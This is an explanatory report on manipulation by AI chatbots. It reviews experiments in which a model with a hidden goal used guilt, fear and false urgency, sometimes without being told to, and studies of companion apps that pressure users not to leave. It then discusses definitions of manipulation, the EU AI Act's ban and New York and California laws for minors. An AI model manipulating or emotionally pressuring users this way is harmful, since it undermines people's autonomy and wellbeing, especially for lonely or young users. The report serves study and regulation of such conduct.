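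The team recruited 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or chose between two invented food supplements. About a third read cards that favoured one option. The others talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of promoting one option. The team told the model to use manipulative tactics, such as guilt, fear and false urgency, in half of these conversations. In the other half, they told it not to deceive anyone or invent information.

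Another AI system then searched the public-policy conversations for eight tactics. It found at least one in 30.3% of the replies from the model told to manipulate, and in 8.8% of the replies from the model not told to. So a developer or customer who gives a model something to promote can get some manipulation without asking for it. But these figures don't show how often an ordinary chatbot manipulates its users, because both versions had a hidden goal.

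More manipulation didn't reliably bring more success. On public policy, both versions changed more minds than the cards did, with no detectable difference between them. In finance, the instruction to manipulate helped on one of four measures. In the health task, the instruction made people more likely to reverse their original preference, while the version without it was worse than the cards at strengthening a preference people already had.

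Some tactics may put people off. Participants were less likely to move towards the model's position when it appealed to guilt or fear, and more likely when it disparaged other people or made participants doubt their surroundings. These are only correlations, and the team didn't correct them for the number of comparisons it made, so they are weaker evidence than the randomised comparison between the two versions.

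Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that even that comparison has a weakness, because they counted any movement towards the model's position as a success, whether it came from a false threat or a sensible explanation. In the finance task, for example, people may have changed their investments partly because conversation helped them understand the funds better than cards did. Google was also assessing its own model, as the developers did in their biology tests.

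A company can't assume that the result of one test holds for every subject and country. The effects were strongest in finance and weakest in health, and participants in India differed from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. The tests also left out companionship and romance, where users may be more attached to the system and so easier to pressure.

### When a companion won't let its user leave

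Companion apps offer an artificial friend, partner or confidant, and many earn more when people stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) studied how six popular apps respond when a user says goodbye.

The researchers collected 200 replies to goodbyes from each of six apps. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies used guilt, the fear of missing out or some other emotional pressure, with rates ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which its maker designed for mental wellbeing, never did this, so the technology doesn't make the behaviour inevitable. Although the paper's summary describes the farewells as real, GPT-4o played the user, and the researchers picked each goodbye from a prepared list. Real users may therefore get such replies more or less often.

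To test whether the tactics work, the researchers built their own chatbot and had 1,161 American adults talk to it for 15 minutes before saying goodbye. Those who got a polite farewell sent a further 0.23 messages on average and left after about 16 seconds. Those who read "But before you go, I want to say one more thing" sent 3.6 messages and stayed for about 98 seconds. A plea in which the chatbot claimed to exist only for the user drew only 0.93 messages.

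Questionnaires suggested that curiosity and anger, but not guilt or enjoyment, kept people chatting. Of the people who replied, about three-quarters repeated that they were leaving, and many were polite. Just after the chatbot pretended to grab his arm, one user offered to come back after eight in the evening.

In a further experiment with 1,137 people, participants recognised the teasing line as manipulative, but they were no more likely to say they would quit the app or warn others about it than after a neutral goodbye. The pretend grab made people much more hostile to the company. Regulators who rely on user complaints may therefore focus on the crudest tactics and miss the most effective one.

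The experiment by De Freitas and colleagues is good evidence that a chatbot can delay someone who has decided to leave. It's much weaker evidence of harm, since the delay was under a minute and a half and they didn't measure lasting harm. The participants were adults who had just started using the chatbot, so we can't tell from the experiment what happens to a lonely teenager who has talked to the same companion for a year.

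### Heavy use and loneliness

The evidence over longer periods is mostly observational, meaning that researchers record what people choose to do rather than assigning it. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the companion app Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who kept up heavy social use of the app reported spending less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others reported lower wellbeing.

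The links were small. Someone whose use was higher by one standard deviation (a measure of how much people differ) scored about 0.02 standard deviations lower on wellbeing through reduced contact. Use at the start of the year had no direct link to wellbeing at the end.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues adjusted for people's wellbeing at the start, which makes their result more convincing than one from a single survey. But they measured later chatbot use, time with other people and wellbeing in the same survey, so it's hard to tell whether chatbot use led people to lose friends or whether people who had lost friends turned to chatbots out of loneliness. Nearly two-thirds of the original participants also didn't return, and they may have been doing better or worse than those who did.

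Other studies report benefits. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) cites research in which an AI companion eased loneliness about as much as talking to another person did. But the effects may change over time. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) describes work in which people turned to companions because they were lonely and then became more isolated.

Experiments that last for weeks are rarer, and they don't all agree. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) summarises one in which heavier chatbot users were lonelier and more emotionally dependent. But even within an experiment, that comparison is observational unless the researchers assigned the amount of use. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a 21-day trial in which 183 people either talked to an AI companion or played word games every day. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved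 more habit-forming. This is evidence that not every companion is addictive, though a trial that small could easily miss a few people who become dependent.

The main worry is severe harm to a small number of users. An average effect close to zero could hide such harm to one user in a thousand, and only a very large study would be likely to find it. Accounts from individual users help to show what the harm looks like. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) classifies cases of people who relied too heavily on AI companions. Distress and dependence recur in these cases, while wider social harm was rare and included one divorce. The lawsuits over chatbots and teenagers allege much worse. A collection of cases can't show how common a harm is or, by itself, what would have happened without the chatbot.

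### Fraud and covert influence

An AI system that can persuade people without tiring is useful to criminals and propagandists. The evidence of such use is largely anecdotal, because it comes from individual operations that someone happened to uncover. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that covert influence operations already use AI to hold text conversations with the public. These reports are evidence of attempts to influence people, but to show an effect, investigators would also need to know how many real people replied and what they did differently afterwards.

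The persuasion experiments don't fill this gap, because they show what can happen once someone has agreed to talk for ten minutes. A propagandist first has to find people willing to do so, and the number he reaches may matter more than how persuasive each conversation is. AI could also help him reach more people, because he no longer needs a person to type every reply.

The losses from fraud, such as the fake dating apps in Anthropic's misuse report, are easier to measure than AI's contribution to those losses. Romance fraud is much older than chatbots, so the victims' total losses would overstate what AI added. A better estimate would subtract what the same gang would have stolen using human staff.

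### Proving "significant harm"

The EU's AI Act bans manipulative techniques only if they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Akbulut and colleagues point out that researchers can't ethically cause real harm to volunteers to measure it, so their own experiments used invented funds and small bonuses. The most rigorous evidence will therefore usually concern trivial harms. Evidence of serious harm will usually come from surveys, court cases and leaked company records, where the cause is open to dispute.

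Researchers can't randomly assign teenagers to a manipulative AI companion, but they could get some of the same evidence by asking some existing users to cut down and comparing them with the rest. An app's owner could also switch off emotional farewells for a random half of its users and see whether they slept more or spent less than the other half. Companies run this sort of comparison all the time to increase use, but they have little commercial reason to publish an unflattering result.

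The words "likely to cause" mean that a regulator doesn't have to wait for a victim. But the regulator still has to argue that a small measured effect implies a large unmeasured one. The teasing goodbye took up about 80 seconds of each person's time. A million such goodbyes would take up more than 20,000 hours, though no single user would have lost enough time to complain about. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that small harms to individuals may add up to a large harm to society. An authority relying on this argument would have to persuade a court that the law lets it add the individual harms together.

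In an individual case, the authority would need to show that the system used a forbidden technique, that the technique changed what the person did, and that the change seriously harmed them. Chat records may quickly settle the first point. The other two depend on what the person would have done otherwise, which even the companion's owner doesn't know. If a rule instead banned apps from pleading with users who have said goodbye, the authority would only need to prove that the app did so.

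## Can manipulation be defined precisely enough to be banned?

If a rule banned apps from pleading with users who have said goodbye, an app could switch to a tactic the rule doesn't mention. A general ban on manipulation would also cover tactics that nobody has invented yet. But to apply it, regulators would need a way to tell manipulation from the ordinary influence people have on each other.

Philosophers haven't agreed on a definition of manipulation, and some doubt that one exists. The EU banned manipulative AI systems anyway, without defining the forbidden techniques. Because the ban requires harm, it is usable in extreme cases but leaves out much of what people ordinarily call manipulation.

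### What manipulative tactics have in common

Irving wants Tonya to change her plans. He has tried reasoning with her, and he isn't willing to use force. He could still charm her, nag her, make her feel guilty, exaggerate the advantages of his plan, make her doubt her own judgement or threaten to end their friendship. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) opens with a list of such tactics, all of which could reasonably count as manipulation. Philosophers usually distinguish them from rational persuasion, which offers good reasons, and from coercion, which leaves no acceptable alternative. They disagree about what the tactics in between have in common.

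One influential definition, from Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's *Online Manipulation* (2019), is that manipulation is influence people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. The definition explains why an advert seems worse if software has secretly timed it for someone's lowest moment, since people can't resist an influence they don't know about. Their *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019) adds that online manipulation exploits weaknesses in how people make decisions. Chatbot researchers still use the idea of hidden influence. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering people towards an objective they can't see.

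Manipulation can be obvious to its target, as guilt trips show. When Irving sighs that he'll just have to spend his birthday alone, Tonya almost certainly notices what he is doing. Some philosophers reply that a manipulator hides his intention even when the influence is obvious, but not every manipulator does. A teenager who nags his parents for a new phone makes it clear what he wants.

On another account, manipulation is influence that bypasses reason. Subliminal advertising would be a clear case if it worked as well as people imagine, because nobody can think critically about an image they didn't notice. But if "bypass" is meant literally, none of Irving's tactics qualifies, since Tonya can still think about what to do. If it means any influence other than rational argument, the definition covers far too much. A photograph of a diseased lung can frighten smokers who already know the facts,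 but few people would call it manipulative. Few would object to someone wearing a suit to an interview either, even though a suit is poor evidence of how a person will work.

Some influence is also unavoidable. A surgeon has to describe an operation somehow, and patients seem more likely to accept it if they hear that 90% survive than if they hear that 10% die. A chatbot has the same problem whenever it chooses its words. But this doesn't excuse every choice of words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that passengers on a crowded train can't help bumping into each other, but that doesn't entitle one of them to bump a rival out of the door on the way to a job interview.

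The philosopher Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulation is a kind of trickery, in which someone tries to make another person's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards for them. A belief falls short if it's false, and an emotion does if it doesn't suit the situation. This account handles guilt trips well, because someone who guilt-trips a friend is trying to make the friend feel guiltier than they should. *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls it the most influential account but argues that it fails. Peer pressure is a difficulty for the account because it needn't involve a trick. If a boy's friends really will laugh at him for refusing a cigarette, his belief that they will is true.

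Treating manipulation as pressure explains that case better. A doctor might make it clear that she'll be upset if a patient refuses a drug, and he might take it to stay on good terms with her. She hasn't coerced him, since he could have refused, but she hasn't convinced him either. But a con man who distracts his victim at the right moment applies no pressure, so not all manipulation is pressure.

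Several philosophers therefore define manipulation as either trickery or pressure. That covers most of the examples, but it doesn't explain why two such different things both count as manipulation. In 2025 Noggle suggested that both lead people into mistakes, because someone who gives in to pressure acts against their own better judgement. Others have stopped looking for a complete definition. Shlomo Cohen, for instance, argues that manipulation is a cluster of features with no sharp boundary.

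A legislature could ban manipulation without defining it precisely. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein doubts that anyone can define the everyday concept precisely, but thinks a law needs only an approximate definition that picks out the kinds of manipulation governments should regulate. He is probably right, since courts already apply imprecise words such as "reasonable" and "negligent". But under an approximate definition, companies can't be sure in advance what they may do.

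### Applying the idea to AI systems

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reviews earlier definitions and finds that they depend on incentives, intent, covertness and harm. Each helps to identify manipulation by an AI system but causes problems when used in a definition.

A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so would raise its reward, the score that developers use to shape its behaviour in training. Researchers can look for incentives by drawing a diagram of causes and effects. For example, if a developer rewards a companion chatbot for how long people spend with it, a reproachful message can raise the reward by making a user feel guilty and stay longer. The path from the message to the reward runs through the user's feelings, so the system has an incentive to change them. But a program that picks maths exercises to improve pupils'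 results has a similar incentive to change what pupils believe, and it would be useless without one. A system may also have an incentive and never act on it, perhaps because its training was too short.

Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably has to be covert. In their view, influence that someone knows about is persuasion if the person accepts it and coercion if not. This is hard to apply to a user who resents a chatbot's plea but stays anyway. She hasn't really accepted the influence, but coercion is an odd word for it when she can close the app. It's also unclear what has to be hidden. Few people understand how a chatbot chooses its words, so by a strict standard nearly everything it does is covert. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) accepts covertness as a good sign of manipulation but warns that relying on it sometimes backfires.

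By one definition, an action harms someone if they would have been better off without it. To apply this to an AI system, researchers have to estimate what a user would have thought or done if she had never used it, since her opinions and habits would have changed somewhat anyway. They also have to decide whether the change was for the worse, which is awkward when the change is political, such as becoming more left-wing. And some apparent manipulation does good. When a government makes organ donation the default, registrations rise largely because people don't bother to opt out.

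### Can software intend to manipulate anyone?

Suppose an app automatically tests farewell messages and keeps whichever one holds users longest. Within a few weeks, it might be telling users that it feels abandoned, although no employee wrote that line or wanted anyone to feel guilty. If a person had chosen the message to make users feel guilty, most people would call it manipulation. Noggle's account of manipulation requires an agent who intentionally influences someone, as Werner explains in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (2024), so it doesn't fit the app well.

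Language models can learn manipulation in similar ways. Carroll and colleagues point out that the novels and websites in the models' training data contain many examples of it. Developers also train models on people's ratings of their answers, and people may rate a confident answer highly even when it is wrong.

A law that required proof of human intent wouldn't cover the app, and it would reward companies for not checking what their systems had learned. But if the law ignored intent altogether, it might cover a reproachful line that the software produced once by chance.

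Carroll and colleagues try to avoid both problems by defining intent in a way that doesn't require a mind. Under their definition, a system intends a behaviour if people can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. One possible test is whether the system adapts. If engineers blocked the message about feeling abandoned and the app found another way to keep people from leaving, that would suggest a systematic pattern. Other tests depend on what the system predicted would happen, which engineers can't easily determine by examining a language model's internals.

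Another option is to judge how careful the company was. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument by Marcia Baron that people can manipulate others without realising it, if they want a particular result and are reckless about how they get it. A similar standard could apply to a developer that trains a system to keep people talking and never checks how it does so. European law comes fairly close to this standard.

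### What the European ban requires

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act prohibits placing on the market, putting into service or using an AI system that deploys "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or ...". The technique must have the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also cause them to take a decision they wouldn't otherwise have taken, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm to them or someone else. An authority has to establish all of these elements.

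The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets each of the EU AI Act's prohibitions. The guidelines aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority. The Commission recommends reading the prohibitions narrowly, since they carry the Act's highest fines.

The Act doesn't define any of the three kinds of technique. According to the guidelines, subliminal techniques include images or sounds too brief or faint for people to notice. Manipulative techniques typically exploit biases or psychological weaknesses in a way that undermines free choice, and deceptive ones present false or misleading information. A chatbot that sometimes makes up facts by mistake doesn't normally count as deceptive if the company has warned users, built in safeguards and kept it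 out of sensitive areas such as health and elections.

The European Commission reads "purposefully" in the ban as covering systems that learned to manipulate without anyone intending it, and cites Carroll and colleagues on how this can happen. Merely incidental behaviour stays outside the ban if the provider took appropriate steps to prevent likely harm. The ban can cover open techniques as well as secret ones, because it also protects people who notice an influence but can't resist it. Guilt trips can therefore qualify, although they don't fit the account of manipulation as hidden influence.

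An authority can rely on either the objective or the effect of distorting behaviour. The objective may belong to the company that made the system, the business using it, or the system itself. If nobody meant to distort behaviour, it's enough that the technique is capable of doing so. The Commission gives the hypothetical example of a well-being chatbot that pushes users to exercise without rest or water until someone has a heart attack. The provider wanted users to be healthy, but it would still break the law if it hadn't taken precautions.

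The technique has to substantially reduce someone's ability to make an informed decision. In the European Commission's view, an informed person understands the options, their risks and benefits, and how the AI system may affect her behaviour. The guidelines borrow a test from consumer law, under which authorities consider how an average member of the targeted group would react. Authorities can consider a particular individual instead if the system tailors its messages so closely that an average means little.

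Consumer law also helps with the requirement that the person take a decision they wouldn't otherwise have taken. An authority has to show that a practice is likely to change an average consumer's decision, but doesn't have to prove that it changed anyone's. The Commission takes the same approach to the AI Act. This is much easier than working out what a particular user would have done if the chatbot had behaved differently.

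The harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. Whether it's significant depends on its severity, how long it lasts, how many people suffer it and how vulnerable they are. The guidelines partly settle whether an authority can add up many small harms. Scale and cumulative effects count, but the effects on individuals must still be "material and significant" in each case. If a million people each lost 80 seconds to a teasing goodbye, the harm would therefore probably not be significant enough. Losing sleep night after night might qualify, even for a single user, because frequent short-term effects can become significant.

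The European Commission also requires a plausible causal link from the technique to the changed behaviour, and from that behaviour to the harm. It matters whether the company could reasonably have foreseen the harm and whether it tried to prevent it. A company isn't responsible if a user becomes depressed because of events in her private life that the company couldn't have known about.

### What the ban leaves alone

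The ban does not cover lawful persuasion, in which the persuader is open about the aim, gives people relevant and accurate information, and leaves them able to weigh it for themselves. Appeals to emotion can also be lawful, as can advertising that uses AI to match people's preferences. Consent sometimes makes an otherwise banned technique lawful. For example, the European Commission would allow a language-learning system to use subliminal techniques on people who know about them and freely agree.

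Some manipulation falls outside the ban because it does no serious harm. The guidelines give the example of a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people quit smoking. Its users may feel uncomfortable for a while, but the benefit to their health is much greater. Many philosophers think manipulation can wrong people even when it benefits them, because it interferes with their ability to decide for themselves. The Act is meant to protect that ability, but it bans manipulation only when serious harm is also likely.

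### Children and other vulnerable people

Article 5(1)(b) prohibits AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. An authority still has to show distorted behaviour and actual or likely significant harm, but not that the system appreciably impaired people's ability to make an informed decision. The European Commission explains that these people are already less able to make such decisions or protect themselves.

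Its examples include a toy that rewards a child with virtual praise for climbing furniture or handling sharp objects, and a system that sells unnecessary insurance to older people by exploiting their reduced mental capacity. A harm acceptable for an adult may be significant for a child. The provision can also cover people who are temporarily unemployed or deep in debt. It doesn't cover loneliness, because anyone can be lonely, so a case about a lonely adult would have to rely on the general ban.

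### A companion that uses guilt

Suppose Marta, who is 34, tells her companion app every night that she's going to bed. The app replies that it will be lonely and asks how she can leave it like this. She usually stays for another two hours. After six months she's exhausted, rarely sees her friends and has had a warning at work.

The company has put the app on the European market, so the ban can apply to it. The replies look like a manipulative technique, and perhaps a deceptive one, because they present the software as having feelings that the company can't show it has. They also look systematic, because they recur every night in an app that earns more when people stay. The company might argue that the model improvised them, but that defence would be more reasonable for a single strange reply.

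Internal documents might show that the company wanted longer sessions and chose guilt to get them. If they don't, the authority can rely on the effect. Marta's goodnight is also unusually good evidence that she would otherwise have ended the chat, but it isn't conclusive, because people often linger after saying goodnight, and in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment a needy plea kept people chatting only slightly longer than a polite farewell.

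The authority would find it harder to show that guilt appreciably impaired Marta's ability to make an informed decision. She knows she's talking to software and that she'll be tired in the morning, so the company can say she made an informed choice and regretted it. The authority can reply that the ban covers influence people notice but can't resist. The authority would have the better argument if Marta had tried several times to cut down and failed.

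One lost evening clearly isn't significant harm, but months of poor sleep and growing dependence might be. The European Commission gives a similar example of psychological harm, in which a companion app makes users emotionally dependent and encourages addiction-like behaviour that could lead to suicide. It also says the ban doesn't cover a companion app whose human-like design makes people use it more, as long as the app uses no other manipulative practices likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependency. Many real apps probably fall between these two cases.

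The company will also look for other causes of Marta's insomnia. If her marriage ended in the same month, the company can blame the divorce. The authority needs only a plausible link, and records of other users who stayed up after similar messages would help to show one. Earlier complaints to the company would help to show that it could have foreseen the harm.

The authority would have a considerably stronger case if Marta were 14. It could use Article 5(1)(b) and avoid the argument about informed decisions, and it could cite the Commission's view that children are particularly likely to form attachments to AI systems.

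### An accurate political chatbot

Now suppose a political party runs a chatbot that argues for abolishing inheritance tax. The chatbot tells people that it's an AI system, that the party pays for it and that it's trying to change their minds. All its claims are accurate. A short conversation shifts opinions by 13 points, about as much as the AI models shifted them in the experiments against human debaters, and some people vote differently as a result.

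The party is using an AI system with the objective of influencing voters, but that isn't the same as distorting their behaviour. Accurate argument from an openly partisan source is close to the European Commission's description of lawful persuasion.

True statements can mislead. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who tries to stop another person from flying by describing real plane crashes. The Court of Justice has also held, in a consumer case, that accurate information can be misleading because of how a trader presents it. A chatbot that described only families who had to sell the farm to pay estate tax, without mentioning how many estates pay nothing, would be more likely to count as manipulative than one that answered questions about both. But a definition can't rest on one-sidedness alone, because it would then cover ordinary campaign leaflets.

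The authority would also struggle to show that the chatbot impaired informed decisions, since people probably leave the conversation knowing more about the tax. The authority's best argument might be that people don't realise how persuasive these systems are, because the Commission expects an informed person to understand how the system may affect her. A clear warning at the start would answer most of this objection.

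Some people voted differently, so the chatbot did lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have taken. Any good argument can do that, so this element alone can't separate manipulation from persuasion.

The case then fails the harm requirement, because changing one's vote isn't a physical or psychological injury, and the parties disagree about whether abolishing the tax would cause economic harm. An authority that treated the new opinion as a harm would be taking sides in the election. The guidelines mention wider harms to society, but mainly as something that can add to the harm individuals suffer.

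The party would face more legal risk if it concealed its role or used personal data to find each voter's fears. The European Commission's examples of manipulation include highly persuasive messages that are based on someone's personal data and lead to significant harm. A separate EU regulation requires explicit consent before anyone uses personal data to target online political adverts.

Even a lie might not fall under Article 5's ban. A chatbot that gave voters the wrong election date would be plainly deceptive, but a lost vote doesn't fit easily among physical, psychological, financial and economic harms. Election law would probably deal with it better.

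### Objections and replies

Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* concludes that the Act's ban on manipulation has a high threshold and some highly subjective elements. It counts the causal link as a fifth condition, beyond the Commission's four. It also questions whether the idea that a subliminal technique may influence people's values and opinions, as well as their decisions, is easy to apply.

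The law doesn't define these techniques, which is a problem for a company that wants to know whether its chatbot may say "I'll miss you". But a more precise law might have covered much less. The Commission's original proposal covered only subliminal techniques, and only in systems intended to change behaviour. The European Parliament pressed for the wider wording, which added manipulative and deceptive techniques and unintended effects. The original version would have been clearer, but it wouldn't have covered Marta's companion, whose pleas aren't subliminal.

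Critics of the harm threshold can say that it excludes the mild, common manipulation that most people encounter. The European Commission answers that other laws still apply. EU consumer law prohibits misleading and aggressive commercial practices without requiring significant harm, data protection law requires companies to treat personal data fairly, and the Digital Services Act prohibits online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate their users. These laws cover online shops and social networks well, but they cover chatbots less completely, because many chatbots aren't online platforms and so fall outside the Digital Services Act's prohibition. The Future of Privacy Forum also wants more guidance on how these laws interact.

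Proving causation may be the most serious practical difficulty. Carroll and colleagues cite the legal scholar Lauren Willis's warning that companies now personalise their messages so much that they may be unable to monitor them all or recover them later. Every chatbot conversation is different, and outsiders rarely get access to the systems they would need to study.

Carroll and colleagues reply that governments shouldn't wait for certainty before taking precautions, and they recommend making audits easier. The Act's "reasonably likely" standard helps governments act without certainty, but it also makes it easier to punish a company for harm it didn't cause. When the fine is large, a court may well require more than a plausible account of how the company caused harm.

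### Fines and enforcement

A company that breaks either prohibition faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover for the previous year, whichever is higher. The percentage is higher for companies with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could have to pay up to €700 million.

National market surveillance authorities, which also check the safety of ordinary products, enforce the ban. They can open a case on their own initiative or in response to a complaint from anyone with grounds to suspect a violation.

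The European Commission's guidelines came only two days after the prohibitions took effect in February 2025, so they had to rely on consumer-law rulings about distorted behaviour. It's uncertain whether any regulator has enforced the ban on manipulation since then. Until courts rule on how much dependence or lost sleep amounts to significant harm, companies will have to guess.

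## Is it easier to ban listed chatbot behaviours?

A law that listed what a chatbot may not do would leave companies less to guess about. New York took this approach in a law that Governor Kathy Hochul signed on October 28, 2026, and that takes effect on January 1, 2027. It names twelve features that chatbots may not offer to children and never uses the word "manipulation".

Listing banned behaviours makes some cases much easier to prove. Suppose Marta, whose companion app says it will be lonely when she goes to bed, were 14 and lived in Brooklyn. Under the EU's ban, an authority would have to show that the app distorted her behaviour and was likely to cause significant harm. In New York, a single message in which the app claimed to feel lonely could be enough. But some items on the list are nearly as vague as "manipulation", and others would block behaviour that most parents would welcome.

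### Which chatbots the New York law covers

New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) applies to any "covered AI companion", which it defines as a generative AI system that people can write or talk to and that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses to user inputs". This definition covers ChatGPT and nearly every other general chatbot, not just artificial friends.

New York's first companion law, in force since November 2025, is narrower. According to The Indian Express, it covers systems designed to simulate a sustained human relationship. Operators must tell users that they aren't talking to a person, both at the start and at least every three hours.

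The new law exempts customer service chatbots, as well as tools for research, technical help or greater efficiency, but only if they can't respond on other topics. Businesses can also use any system internally. A coding assistant that discusses only code would probably be exempt. Many assistants wouldn't be, because they run on general-purpose models and will also chat about things like a pupil's bad day.

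### The twelve categories

An operator, meaning whoever provides the chatbot, may not give a minor a chatbot that at any point in a conversation:

1. suggests that it is human, alive or able to feel human emotions;
2. claims or implies a personal or professional relationship with the user, or the role of an authority figure;
3. presents its output as personal opinions or emotional appeals;
4. engages in flattery or sycophancy;
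5. asks about the user's emotions without prompting, beyond a direct response to what the user wrote;
6. uses health or personal information that the user gave more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session;
7. deceives minors about its mechanical, non-sentient nature;
8. has some other feature that simulates companionship or deceives minors, if the attorney general has identified it in regulations;
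9. endorses, promotes or facilitates suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or illegal or abusive drug or alcohol use;
10. encourages the user to keep the conversations secret, withdraw from other people or avoid seeking help;
11. puts keeping the user engaged ahead of its own safety guardrails;
12. produces, describes or facilitates sexually explicit conduct or child sexual abuse material.

The attorney general doesn't have to prove that a child suffered harm or that the company intended harm. A saved conversation might supply most of the evidence.

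### When nobody has checked the user's age

The law defines a "covered minor" as a user whom the operator actually knows to be under 18. That definition alone would give companies a reason not to ask users their age, but the law also requires operators to use an approved method to establish that a user isn't a minor before offering them any of the listed features. Adults who haven't proved their age therefore get the same restricted chatbot as children.

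The Business Council's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, a lobbying memo on an earlier version of the bill, objected that mandatory age checks contradicted the "actual knowledge" standard. The final text still contains both, and they can coexist. The age check is the stricter requirement, because an operator that doesn't know a user's age hasn't met the second condition.

Until the state's detailed rules take effect, operators must offer more than one way to check a user's age. At least one must either work without government identification or keep the user anonymous to the operator. Operators can accept a user's own statement of her age only if she says she is a minor. They must normally delete the information immediately after the check.

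Those detailed rules may come from New York's SAFE for Kids Act, which restricts personalised social media feeds. In November the trade group NetChoice challenged what appears to be the same act, a New York law on what social media companies can show to under-18s (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *NetChoice Sues Over NY Teen Social Media Restriction Law*). A win for NetChoice wouldn't necessarily help chatbot companies, because the chatbot law has its own temporary standard for age checks.

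### Penalties

The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 for each violation and can also ask a court to order damages, refunds, the surrender of profits, and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. An earlier version of the bill would have let individuals sue, according to BillTrack50, but the final text leaves enforcement to the attorney general.

The law doesn't specify whether violations are counted per message, per conversation or per child. If they were counted per message, a thousand flattering replies could cost a company $25 million.

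### The vagueness comes back

The Indian Express points out that the law doesn't define "flattery or sycophancy". Suppose a 15-year-old shows a chatbot her first short story, and it tells her that the opening is gripping. This is flattery only if the opening is dull, so an official would have to judge the story before judging the chatbot. Philosophers who define manipulation as trickery have much the same problem.

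The ban on "personal opinions" is also hard to apply. If a pupil asks which of two essay plans is better, "I'd choose the second" sounds like an opinion, while "the second answers the question more directly" probably doesn't, although both replies recommend the same plan. A developer could comply by removing the first person from the chatbot's replies, which would do little to protect users.

*New York Bans Artificial Intelligence Features For Children* (Stieber, 2026) reports that Tech:NYC, an industry group whose members include Meta, warned that the law could force companies to restrict minors' access to tutoring tools, homework help, coding assistants and career platforms. The law doesn't require this, since a company can remove the forbidden features and keep the tool. But a program that calls itself "your tutor" arguably implies a professional relationship, and a company unsure whether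 its program does may exclude teenagers rather than risk the fine.

Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, said in the Associated Press' *New York Enacts Ban on 'Unsafe' Chatbot Behavior With Kids* (2026) that several categories are broad or undefined, which leaves open "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". Her criticism is harder to dismiss than the industry's because she does not sell chatbots. She also thought other states might copy the New York or California approach.

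In public, supporters have mostly answered by pointing to the danger, which is a reason to act quickly but doesn't explain what counts as flattery. The Tech Oversight Project (2026) blamed chatbots for driving young people to self-harm, disordered eating and suicide, and urged Hochul to sign the bill as passed. Alex Bores, who sponsored it in the Assembly, said legislators could no longer tell parents they weren't taking their children's safety seriously, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*.

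The law offers a better answer by letting the attorney general issue regulations. She could define flattery and publish examples, which would give companies some certainty. But her office helped write the bill, according to Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), and will bring the lawsuits. Companies might therefore reasonably prefer someone else to decide what the words mean.

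### Precise rules can be wrong too

The twelve-hour limit on personal information is probably the most exact item on the list. It would stop a companion chatbot from storing a child's insecurities and using them weeks later. Read literally, it would also stop a chatbot from using what a child said about her nut allergy when she asks for a biscuit recipe the next day, or from taking into account in the morning that she mentioned suicide the night before.

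A list can also ban a less effective tactic and miss a more effective one. In De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, a teasing goodbye kept people chatting much longer than a needy plea did. New York clearly bans a plea in which the chatbot claims to have feelings. The teasing line contains no such claim or flattery, so it may be legal unless the attorney general adds it under the eighth category. That category lets the state respond to new tactics, but companies won't know in advance what she will add.

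### California's reasonable measures

California's first companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on January 1, 2026, and dealt mainly with procedures and reminders. Operators had to watch for signs of suicidal thinking, refer users to help, and take reasonable measures to keep sexually explicit material from children, according to CalMatters (2025). TechInformed's *California passes SB 243 first child safety rules for AI chatbots* explains that operators also had to remind children every three hours that they were talking to AI, and that users who could show an injury could sue.

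In 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, California Legislature's *AB 1064* (2025), which would have kept children from using companion chatbots that were "foreseeably capable" of harmful behaviour such as encouraging self-harm. Newsom feared that this would amount to a ban on children using companion chatbots. His concern was plausible, because a determined user can eventually get most chatbots to produce something harmful, and a developer can hardly promise that its model is incapable of it.

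Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119 on September 10, 2026. It is known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI, which Raine's parents are suing, publicly supported the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026). SB 1119 replaces SB 243's duties for known minors but keeps that law's suicide and self-harm protocol, which protects users of any age.

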